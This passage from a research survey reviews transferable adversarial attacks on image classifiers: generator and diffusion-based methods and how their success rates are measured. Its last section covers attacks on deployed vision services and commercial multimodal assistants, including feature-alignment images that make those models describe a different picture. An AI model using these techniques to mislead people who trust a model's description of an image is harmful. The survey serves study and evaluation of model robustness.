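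Other evidence is more ambiguous. When Liu, Peng and colleagues hid the buttons in a picture of a trench coat, the classifier's answer changed to "lab coat" with 80% confidence. Adding more sea-lion patterns to a picture raised the confidence in "sea lion" from 87% to 99%. These tests show that classifiers respond to the detail and amount of class features, which is not in dispute. The researchers also compared the features of perturbations with those of real pictures of the target class, and found cosine similarities between 0.61 and 0.67 for three generators. But a network computed those features, so a pattern that exploited a blind spot could score just as well.

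Models that depend less on faint textures are a better test. Naseer and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on ResNet-50 networks trained in other ways.

| Victim's training | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Stylised pictures only | 30.2% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial, with a budget of 1/255 | 0.6% | 16.4% |

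Training on stylised pictures makes a network rely more on shape, because the textures no longer match the objects. If TTP planted clear shapes, it should fool such a network far more often than 30.2% of the time. The low rates suggest that much of the perturbation is texture or patterns that people would not recognise. TTP could still be planting genuine features, since a faint one might become strong enough at the larger budget.

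*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a theorem for the planting account, deriving a lower bound on targeted transfer from the margin that an ideal classifier, free of any real network's errors, would give the target class. The derivation assumes that this margin does not shrink as the added content becomes more closely related to the target, which is close to the claim in dispute. The theorem therefore establishes a consequence of planting but cannot show that real generators plant content.

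*NAT* (2025) found that earlier untargeted generators were designed to disrupt a whole layer but mainly disrupted a few neurons associated with a similar concept. Training separate generators against individual neurons improved transfer. This fits the idea of shared weak points, since the attack needs no picture of a negative class. However, a neuron that responds to a concept may also respond to that concept's real features.

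Repeating the fixed-rule version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with perturbations from a generator could help to separate these explanations. If the new classifier recognised real photographs of the target classes, the perturbations must have carried useful features of those classes; otherwise, they would look more like blind spots. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples showed that both outcomes are possible for perturbations that fool the original network equally well.

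Another test would change only the guide image, replacing a real owl with a picture that contains no owl but that the surrogate classifies as one. If both guided AIM equally well, the surrogate's response would matter more than the picture's content. If real owls worked better on unseen victim models, that would favour the planting explanation.

### Victims trained on other data or other classes

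Planted features should also work on a victim that learned the class from different photographs, but most tests of "cross-domain" transfer do not cover this case. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, a generator trained on paintings produced examples that transferred from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 with 45.5% success, compared with 45.8% for one trained on ImageNet photographs. However, the target pictures and the training data for both the surrogate and the victim all came from ImageNet.

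TTAA depended more on the images it altered. With paintings, its success rate for attacks transferred from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 fell from 95.1% to 39.1%, slightly below TTP's 42.5%. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rate fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, call the use of the victim's training data a form of data leakage and present a generator that avoids it. Their method, CD-MTA, uses a picture of the target class as a guide and makes the altered image's middle-layer features match the picture's, position by position. It uses no class labels or logits. Layers with a resolution of 14 by 14 worked best. Later layers and logits worked less well, probably because they are tied more closely to the training classes.

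They compared it with CGNC and GAKer, an earlier generator guided by pictures. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAKer to reach classes absent from its training. All three generators were trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The victim was DenseNet-121 for the first row, ResNet-50 for birds, aircraft and cars, and one publicly available classifier for each of the last two sets. "Chance" is one divided by the number of classes.

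| What the victim classifies | Chance | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 800 classes new to the generator | 0.1% | 2.1% | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| Birds (200 classes) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Aircraft (100 classes) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 13.4% |
| Cars (196 classes) | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| House numbers (10 classes) | 10% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |
| STL-10 photographs (10 classes) | 10% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |

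GAKer can target ImageNet classes that are new to its generator, but it succeeds far less often than with classes the generator was trained on. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 was 82.2% for the training classes and 26.0% for the new ones. (Their text gives 41.69% for the second figure, but their table lists that number for the surrogate, ResNet-50.) The new classes were new only to the generator, since the frozen network that GAKer uses to process the guiding picture had been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

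On other datasets, CGNC and GAKer had almost no control over the victim's prediction. Gonçalves and colleagues found a sign that both methods overfit to the training classes. They generated 40,000 examples aimed only at the 800 new classes. Of the CGNC and GAKer examples that the victims misclassified, about 30% were classified as one of the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise. The percentage for CD-MTA was close to that for random noise.

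CD-MTA's results offer some support for planting. Without using the victim's data, it got the victim to predict the target bird species or aircraft model much more often than chance, but it failed on most images and did worse than chance on STL-10. A guide from an unfamiliar class seems to carry over some real structure, but not enough to control the victim's prediction reliably.

Causing any error is much easier than causing a chosen one. AIM's untargeted generator, trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate, lowered the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 82.8% to 40.3% with a budget of only 10/255. The earlier generators CDA and BIA, which use no guiding image, lowered it only to 52.5% and 52.7%. An attacker who knows neither the victim's data nor its classes can therefore still reduce its accuracy considerably, but has little control over which wrong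 answer it gives.

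## Diffusion models guided between the true class and a negative class

The generators in the previous section add a bounded perturbation to an existing photograph. A diffusion model can make a new picture, and an attacker can steer it so that a person sees one class while a classifier predicts another. Researchers call such pictures unrestricted adversarial examples because they have no perturbation budget. The true class of a new picture is the class the attacker asked the model to draw, so someone has to check that the picture shows it.

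### Making a picture from noise

A diffusion model trains on photographs with random noise added. At noise level $t$, the noisy image is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t \epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the photograph and $\epsilon$ is the noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail.

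A label or text prompt $y$ tells the model what to draw. In classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the method exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right)$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one value in the image without a prompt and 0.52 with the prompt "burger". A weight $w$ of 7.5 raises the prediction to 0.65, so the picture moves much further towards what distinguishes burgers from pictures in general. The method needs no separate classifier, but an attacker can add one.

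### Adding a surrogate's gradient

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, let the diffusion model take each step towards the true class, then move the result slightly in the direction that raises the surrogate's probability for a negative class $\tilde y$:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise scale at the step and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. AdvDiff also computes this gradient on the finished image, adds it to the starting noise and generates the image again.

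A second version drops the negative class and only lowers the surrogate's probability for the true class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this version fooled ResNet-152 52.0% of the time, Inception-v3 42.7% and the transformer ViT-B 36.0%, compared with 20.5%, 14.9% and 17.8% for the version guided towards a negative class. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer of negative-class guidance to differences between the models' decision boundaries. The second version also made poorer pictures, and some of its successes may come from damage to the image.

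*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps the gradient towards the negative class and adds a reference photograph intended to protect the true class. A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that most support the true class, and the method blends those parts into the generated image at every step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv averaged 51.2% on nine victim models, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff.

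### How NatADiff draws on the negative class

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) begins with photographs that classifiers get wrong without any attack. These often contain something that usually accompanies the wrong class. ResNet-50, for instance, seems to associate vehicles beside snowbanks with snowplows. Several models often misclassify the same photograph, perhaps because they have learned the same shortcuts.

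A surrogate's gradient alone does little to exploit such shortcuts. Collins and colleagues found that it barely changed the picture, so the result was close to an ordinary small perturbation. NatADiff therefore also asks the diffusion model to draw features of the negative class:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_y + \rho\mu\, v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\,\beta_t\, g$$

- $v_y$ is the difference that the true-class prompt makes to the predicted noise, as in classifier-free guidance.
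- $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ is the same difference for a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger".
- $\mu$, between 0 and 1, divides the guidance between the two prompts. With $\omega$ and $\rho$ at 7.5 and $\mu$ at 0.2, the true class has a weight of 6.0 and the combined prompt 1.5.
- $g$ is the surrogate's gradient towards the negative class, scaled to length 1.

The combined prompt involves no classifier, so this part of the guidance cannot overfit to the surrogate. To compute $g$, NatADiff first estimates the finished picture from the noisy one, because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. It then averages the surrogate's logits over transformed copies, much as the diverse inputs method does. For part of the process, it also adds noise back and repeats each step so that the diffusion model can repair distortions. If the surrogate does not predict the negative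 class at the end, NatADiff increases $s$ and starts again, for up to five attempts. One picture takes about 103 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for projected gradient descent.

The negative class is either picked at random or is the class whose name is closest to the true class according to CLIP. Collins and colleagues call the random version "targeted", but in both versions they count any prediction other than the true class as a success. Their success rates therefore do not measure how often a victim predicts the negative class.

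### Transfer to convolutional networks and transformers

The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged separately over four convolutional victims and four transformer victims. "Surrogate gradient only" is Collins and colleagues' version of AdvDiff. ACA uses a diffusion model to alter the content of an existing photograph.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Convolutional victims | Transformers |
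|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 5.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.4% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 52.2% | 47.0% |
| Surrogate gradient only, random class | 99.6% | 33.0% | 29.9% |
| Surrogate gradient only, similar class | 99.9% | 41.7% | 36.2% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 68.1% | 60.4% |

NatADiff beat every other attack on all eight victims when the negative class was similar to the true class, but it was behind ACA on three of the four transformers when the negative class was random. The advantage of similar classes fits Waseda and colleagues' finding that models tend to confuse an image with classes that resemble it. The two adversarially trained convolutional victims did about as badly as the others, which is unsurprising because adversarial training prepares a model only for small perturbations.

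The baseline for these attacks should be pictures from the same diffusion model without adversarial guidance, rather than real photographs, but the comparison does not include such pictures. Classifiers might get many of them wrong. When the surrogate's gradient alone guided the pictures towards a random class, they fooled the other models 31% to 34% of the time on average, whether the surrogate was ResNet-50, Inception-v3 or the large transformer ViT-H. Such similar rates from such different surrogates suggest that the other models would misclassify many of the generated pictures even without adversarial guidance, perhaps because the diffusion model draws some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes badly. In a small test with very weak guidance from ResNet-50, the pictures fooled ResNet-50 38% of the time and the other models 26% to 38%.

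Visible artefacts in the images can also raise the success rate. With ViT-H as the surrogate, random negative classes gave an average success rate of 70.0% on the other models, compared with 66.0% for similar classes. Collins and colleagues attribute this reversal to artefacts in the random-class images.

### What the combined prompt contributes

An ablation of NatADiff varied only $\mu$, keeping the surrogate's gradient towards the negative class. The rates below are averages over the eight victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen negative classes.

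| $\mu$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.7% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 65.9% |

At the recommended $\mu$ of 0.2, the combined prompt adds 5.1 percentage points. The transformed copies add more, since success falls from 51.8% to 42.4% without them. Even with $\mu$ at 0, NatADiff does much better than the surrogate's gradient alone, which averaged 31.4%. Most of its lead therefore comes from how it computes and applies the gradient. The wording of the combined prompt made only a modest difference.

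Raising $\mu$ to 0.5 increases measured transfer by another 14 points, but at high values some pictures show both objects and others show only the negative class. Some of the victim's answers that count as errors at the setting with the highest measured transfer may therefore be correct. Collins and colleagues inspected pictures by eye and chose 0.2 to avoid such pictures.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores give mixed support to the idea that NatADiff imitates natural mistakes. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. Against ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers naturally misclassify, NatADiff's random-class pictures scored 77.3 and pictures made with the surrogate's gradient alone scored 92.4. But the similar-class pictures, which transferred best, scored 95.9, no closer to natural mistakes than the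 ordinary photographs in the comparison, at 94.7, so resemblance to natural mistakes doesn't explain why they transferred better. The similar-class pictures were closer to standard ImageNet photographs than the random-class pictures were, with an FID of 51.4 against 66.5.

### Switching the prompt partway through

*ObjectAdv* (2026), by Zhao, Liang and colleagues, stays closer to an original photograph. It converts the photograph into a partly noisy state, then restores it with Stable Diffusion. In the early steps, the prompt names the true class, which fixes the layout and the object's shape. For the last five of 50 steps, the method switches to a different prompt, such as "cockatoo" for a picture of a lorikeet, and adjusts the image to raise the surrogate's loss on the true class. A mask based on the diffusion model's attention confines the changes to the object.

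The paper describes the second prompt both as a wrong category and as a synonym for the true one, found with ChatGPT. A real synonym would not be a negative class. Removing the switch lowered the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, from 99.2% to 93.8%. The ablation has no transfer results, so it does not show whether the switch helps an example fool other models.

Zhao, Liang and colleagues argue that other diffusion attacks transfer mainly because they distort the picture. To test this, they counted an attack as successful only if the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure of closeness to the original photograph, was above 22. The success rates are averages over five victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

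| Attack | All pictures | PSNR above 22 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| DiffAttack | 62.0% | 33.2% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 6.7% |
| ObjectAdv | 45.3% | 40.8% |

ObjectAdv has the lowest rate of the four without the filter and the highest with it. But PSNR penalises any departure from the original, including one that looks natural. AdvDiff generates a new picture, so it is almost certain to fail this test even when the picture is good. The filter is useful for showing which attacks fool victims while staying close to a photograph, but it does not check whether a person still sees the true class.

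### Putting the negative class beside the subject

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* moves the evidence for the wrong class from the main subject to a second object, the carrier, which it adds to the background. It then uses ResNet-50's gradient to push the whole picture towards the target class. To make a classifier label a picture of a cat as an ambulance, the carrier could be a minivan or an actual ambulance. The researchers tried three ways of building the picture, with 20 subjects and 30 target classes. The table gives the average success rate on five victim classifiers, counting an attack as successful if the target class is among the victim's top five predictions.

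| How the attack builds the picture | Carrier from another class | Carrier from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the subject onto a new background, then attacks | 7.2% | 34.2% |
| Repaints the background, then attacks | 3.0% | 52.1% |
| Attacks while repainting the background | 5.1% | 55.1% |

Without a carrier the rate was 2.2%, so nearly all the transfer comes from drawing the target class in the picture. If the picture contains an ambulance, a victim classifier that lists "ambulance" has hardly made an error. Mistaking a minivan for an ambulance would be a real error, but attacks of that kind seldom transferred.

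The researchers also recalculated success after excluding pictures for which the classifier already ranked the target in its top five before the attack. With target-class carriers, this removed nearly half of the repainted pictures from the ResNet-50 test. Success on ResNet-50 hardly changed for the two methods that attack a finished picture, but fell from 90.7% to 82.5% for the method that attacks during repainting. Average transfer fell by about four points for each method, from 20.7% to 16.7%, from 27.6% to 23.2% and from 30.1% to 26.2%. These averages include carriers from other classes, where almost nothing was excluded, so the fall for target-class carriers alone is probably larger.

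The corrected rates still don't solve the main problem, because the exclusion depends on the classifier's output before the attack rather than on what the pictures show. If a picture contains a real ambulance that the victim lists only after the attack, the picture stays in the test and counts as a success.

### Whether the true class survives

Researchers can safely keep the original label when the perturbation budget is small, but without a budget they need to know what a person sees in the final picture. Suppose an attacker generates 100 pictures of burgers, with "banana" as the negative class, and the victim classifier labels 60 of them as something other than "burger". The reported success rate is 60%. But if people see only a burger in 80 of the pictures, both foods in 12 and only a banana in 8, and the victim classifier labels all 20 pictures containing a banana as "banana", then it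 made 40 clear errors on the 80 burger-only pictures, a rate of 50%.

Three of these studies include human judgements, but each asked a different question.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Whether AdvDiff's handwritten digits had changed class | Changed in 102 of 1,000 judgements |
| Collins and colleagues | Whether NatADiff's pictures contained the true class, the negative class or neither | True class 91%, negative class 7%, neither 2% |
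| *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* | Which of four labels best described the primary subject | Intended subject in 5,398 of 5,400 pictures, by majority vote |

The AdvDiff check covers only digits, not the ImageNet images used to measure transfer. An older attack based on a different kind of image generator did far worse in the same check, where the digit had changed in 425 of 1,000 judgements.

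NatADiff's check, which used 22 participants and a sample of 60 pictures made with $\mu$ at 0.2, is the most relevant. Lost labels alone cannot account for NatADiff's transfer. If 9% of the pictures had lost their true class and all of them had counted as successes, a success rate of 51.8% would still be 47.0% on the remaining pictures. But the check used only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people struggle with categories such as dog breeds. Similar-class guidance often chooses such neighbouring breeds, so the check is least informative for the version that transfers best. A person who saw both classes in a picture could also answer "true class", even though the victim's answer was something else that was really there.

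The carrier study has the largest check, with three annotators for every picture. Because annotators had to choose one label, their answers establish that the cat is still the main subject but do not rule out an ambulance in the background.

ObjectAdv relies on similarity to the original photograph and on automatic quality scores, with no human check. ScoreAdv's reference photograph should help preserve the true class, but blending in part of it does not guarantee that people will see that class in the result.

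The carrier paper also tested an adaptation of NatADiff that used a different diffusion model and had to draw specific subjects, such as a particular teapot. Each of the 600 pairs of pictures had one made with adversarial guidance and one made without it. In 191 pairs, a segmentation model could not find the subject in at least one picture. In 157 of those, it could not find the subject in the picture made without adversarial guidance. This task was harder than the original NatADiff's, so the failures do not measure the original's error rate, but they show why researchers should inspect the pictures made without adversarial guidance as well as those made with it.

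### Why these rates cannot be compared with those of budgeted attacks

A diffusion attack can change the pose, background and texture, or add another object. These changes are far larger than a budget of 16/255 allows, so a higher success rate may simply reflect this freedom. Dai and colleagues say that a clear comparison isn't possible, because a newly generated picture has no original with a known label.

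Because a generated image has no original, researchers also cannot limit the test to images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, unless they generate a matching image with the adversarial guidance switched off. The choice of baseline matters too, because Collins and colleagues compare NatADiff with projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, which were not designed to transfer, but not with the strong transfer attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

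Reported transfer rates vary widely, even among studies of the same diffusion attack. For AdvDiff images made on ResNet-50 and tested on ViT-B, Dai and colleagues report 17.8% with guidance towards a negative class and 36.0% without it, Huang and Tang report 40.4%, and Zhao, Liang and colleagues report 57.9%.

A fairer test would generate each picture twice from the same starting noise, with and without adversarial guidance, and ask people to name every class they see in each. It would count only pairs in which people see the true class and no trace of the negative class, and in which the victim classified the unguided picture correctly. Repeating the test with a random class in the combined prompt, while the surrogate's gradient still pointed to the original negative class, would show whether the choice of class in the prompt matters.

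## Tests on deployed vision systems

Most victim models in the studies above were networks that researchers could download and test as often as they liked. Attacks on a deployed system are harder to run and score. The service may resize or compress each uploaded picture, and its labels may not match the surrogate's. Papernot and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training surrogates on the labels the services returned. Later researchers mostly made their examples on published networks and used the deployed service only to test them.

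### Clarifai

Liu and colleagues tested adversarial examples on Clarifai, a commercial service that labels photographs, in their 2016 study. They first sent it 100 unaltered pictures and judged all its answers correct. They then sent 400 adversarial examples, half untargeted and half targeted. Half of each kind were made by attacking VGG-16 alone, and half by attacking four networks together. For each targeted example, they chose by hand a target class unrelated to the picture.

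Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, though the paper gives no exact figure. The targeted examples had these results.

| Targeted examples made on | Labels unrelated to the true class | Labels close to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

The targeted examples usually caused an error, but seldom the intended one. Examples made using four networks worked better, but they also changed the pictures more, by a root mean square of about 31 on the 255-point scale compared with 24 for VGG-16. On ResNet-152, which Liu and colleagues had left out of the four, the same examples produced the target class 38% of the time. They therefore seem to have produced the intended answer about half as often on the unknown service.

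The scoring was also subjective, because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. For an image of a viaduct with the target "window screen", Clarifai's labels changed from "bridge" and "arch" to "window" and "wall". For an image of a dog sled with the target "rose hip", Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". A stricter judge might accept the first result and reject the second.

### Four cloud services

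In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to make 180 settings, and used 200 photographs for object recognition and 200 for gender classification. They tested Google's service only on object recognition because it does not classify gender.

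These services return several labels with confidence scores, so counting only the top label would be unfair. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%, all of which are correct. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class. They counted an answer as wrong if none of those labels scored above 50% for Google and Amazon, or above 10% for the other two services.

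The first two columns of figures below are averages over all the object-recognition settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Wrong answers | Surrogate's wrong label appeared | Wrong answers with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because one response may contain both the true label and the wrong one. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results, since other classes or thresholds could change the order.

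Random noise caused more errors than the average attack on every service, even though it used no gradient. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by the same amount, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate. The averages include attacks that are at a disadvantage because they make very small changes. But even the fast gradient sign method, one of the strongest attacks in the study, reached only about 31% on Google with ResNet surrogates, according to the paper's regression. Many of the errors may therefore occur because noisy pictures are hard to recognise, not because the surrogate and the service share a weakness. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory tests, however, Gaussian noise did far worse than their attacks.

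Mao and colleagues also compared their results with beliefs from earlier laboratory work. They confirmed that one-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones, but several other beliefs did not hold or needed qualification.

| Laboratory belief | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| Target classes almost never carry over | The surrogate's wrong label appeared for 3% to 10% of examples |
| Simpler surrogates work better | ResNet depth made no difference in the object test, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks |
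| VGG networks are the best surrogates | No architecture was best throughout |
| A higher limit per pixel value improves transfer | The ℓ2 length of the change predicted errors far better than the limit did |
| A larger lead in logits on the surrogate improves transfer | A larger lead in probability was a better predictor |

The contradictions are milder than they appear in the table. Label rates of 3% to 10% are still low, and the surrogates had only ten classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000. The result on simple surrogates doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues, because they measured complexity by how variable the loss is, while Mao and colleagues used depth and number of parameters.

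In the object test, pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet lowered the rate of wrong answers by 1.8 percentage points but raised the rate at which the surrogate's wrong label appeared by 2.0 points. If pretraining simply made the surrogate more like the victim, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is not a well-defined concept, which agrees with the mixed results for deepfake detectors. The surrogate's training and depth mattered little overall. Differences between the services explained about 65% of the variation in wrong answers, and the choice of attack explained most of the rest.

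### Targeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Qin, Fan and colleagues had much more success against Google in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). They used a single ResNet-50 to make targeted examples from 500 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A strong combination of earlier methods succeeded on 232 of them (46.4%). Adding reverse adversarial perturbation, which searches for flat regions of the loss, raised this to 342 (68.4%).

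Mao and colleagues found the surrogate's wrong label in only 10.0% of Google's responses, but their average includes many weak attacks, and they ignored labels with a confidence below 50%. Qin and colleagues counted a success if the target class appeared anywhere among the ten labels Google returned, and they treated classes with similar meanings as the same. Qin and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks is sound because they scored both the same way, but 68.4% is a generous estimate of how well an attacker can control Google's labels.

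The figure may also depend on the network Google was using at the time. In laboratory tests, the same attack from ResNet-50 produced the target class 64.1% of the time on Inception-v3 but only 7.4% on the transformer ViT-B/16. A service that has changed its architecture since 2022 could give a very different result.

### CLIP encoders

Many newer systems describe a picture or answer questions about it instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. An image encoder such as CLIP's turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to write the text. An attacker who misleads the encoder can mislead every system that relies on it, and many CLIP-type encoders are free to download and use as surrogates.

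Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made universal noise patterns for such encoders. For classification, an encoder picks the class whose written description best fits the picture. The team collected up to 64 surrogate encoders, but each step of the attack used only a few, favouring those the pattern had fooled least so far. They tested the patterns on nine other encoders, with a budget of 12/255.

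With one surrogate, the average success rate over eight datasets was 48.4%. It rose to 69.2% with a pool of 16 surrogates, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. These rates measure the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 60% to 15% counts as 75%. Choosing at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%, so the number of surrogates mattered more than the selection rule.

The patterns also worked on models that the attack was not designed for. On one set of photographs, the best pattern cut the caption scores of four vision-language models, by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. All four are research models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how the patterns would affect a commercial product.

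Huang and colleagues report that many of the untargeted patterns looked to people like buildings mixed with meaningless text, while the encoders associated them with unrelated things, such as cheese. This suggests that the perturbations exploit blind spots rather than plant real features. But the training data clearly shapes the patterns too, since encoders trained on remote-sensing images produced patterns that resembled such images.

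### Commercial multimodal models

The largest recent tests on commercial models appear in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). Its attack, IAU-FOA, uses five open encoders as surrogates and changes one photograph until its features resemble those of a photograph of something else, both for the whole picture and for smaller parts. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

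The researchers made 1,000 such examples and asked each commercial model to describe each one in at most 25 words. They also had the model describe the second photograph. GPT-4o then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The last column gives the best result among seven earlier attacks for the first six models, and the better of two for GPT-5.6 Luna.

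| Model | IAU-FOA | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |

The GPT-5.6 Luna result comes from a second round in August 2026, which also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on these five models.

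A language model is an imperfect judge, and a description that mentions both subjects might pass the threshold. But accidental passes must be rare, because two of the earlier attacks scored below 1% on average under the same rules. The source photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than the ones people usually upload, so the results may not hold for larger photographs.

Newer versions are not always harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. None of these studies tests the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models that were current in December 2026, and some recent papers still use much older ones. For example, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (August 2026) tests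 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL.

That paper scores untargeted attacks in two ways. The first is to ask the model whether the picture shows the true class and count "no" as a success. The second is to ask the model for the main object and have another model check the answer. The open-ended question is probably the better test, since a model that is merely unsure might answer "no" to the first.

An attack that works through a developer interface might fail in a consumer product that processes uploads differently. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that worked in the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. The examples cover only five pairs of pictures, so they show that the attack can survive the upload but don't measure how often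 it does.

It is less clear how much skill such attacks require. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, because the commercial models differ more from the surrogates. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore add several surrogates and diverse inputs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 using only plain projected gradient descent on several public CLIP models, a technique they date to 2016.

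An attacker can usually test adversarial examples in private and discard those that fail before using one on anyone. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one that works. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates the risk from an attacker who has access to the product.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues worry mainly about people who trust a model's answer. Someone might ask a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine or which of several watches to buy, and get a confident answer about a different picture from the one they see. They add that a model that can look up the news will not confirm a false report that a famous person died today, whatever picture it perceives. An attacker would have to pair the false headline with an innocent question such as "who is it?", so that a true answer about the hidden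 picture misleads the reader.

### Negative classes in the tests on deployed systems

Every targeted attack uses a negative class, so the tests on Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision and the commercial multimodal models all show that guided examples can work on deployed systems. IAU-FOA is the most similar to AIM, because both use a picture of something else to guide the attack. But all the attacks in the IAU-FOA comparison use the same target pictures, so the results show which targeted attack works best but don't show whether steering towards a negative class helps an example transfer.

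Mao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Two of their nine attacks push the image towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, one in a single step and the other in many. Each has an untargeted counterpart that only pushes the image away from the true class. The table gives the results for object recognition with ResNet surrogates, in percentage points above or below the baseline, a universal perturbation.

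| Attack | Wrong answers | Surrogate's wrong label appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One step, away from the true class | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| One step, towards the least likely class | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| Many steps, away from the true class | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | +0.2 | −2.8 |

Steering towards the least likely class barely changed the number of errors, but it made the surrogate's wrong label three to five points less likely to transfer. With VGG surrogates, the guided one-step attack caused 4.4 points fewer errors than the unguided version. These results fit Waseda and colleagues' finding that two models seldom agree on a distant negative class.

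In the gender test, the guided attacks produced error rates about two to three percentage points lower than the unguided attacks did. This is odd because, with only two classes, pushing a picture away from one is the same as pushing it towards the other. The attacks should differ only when the surrogate misclassifies the original picture. The class it scores lowest is then the true class, so the guided attack pushes the picture towards its true class. The gap may therefore come from the surrogate's mistakes rather than from guidance.

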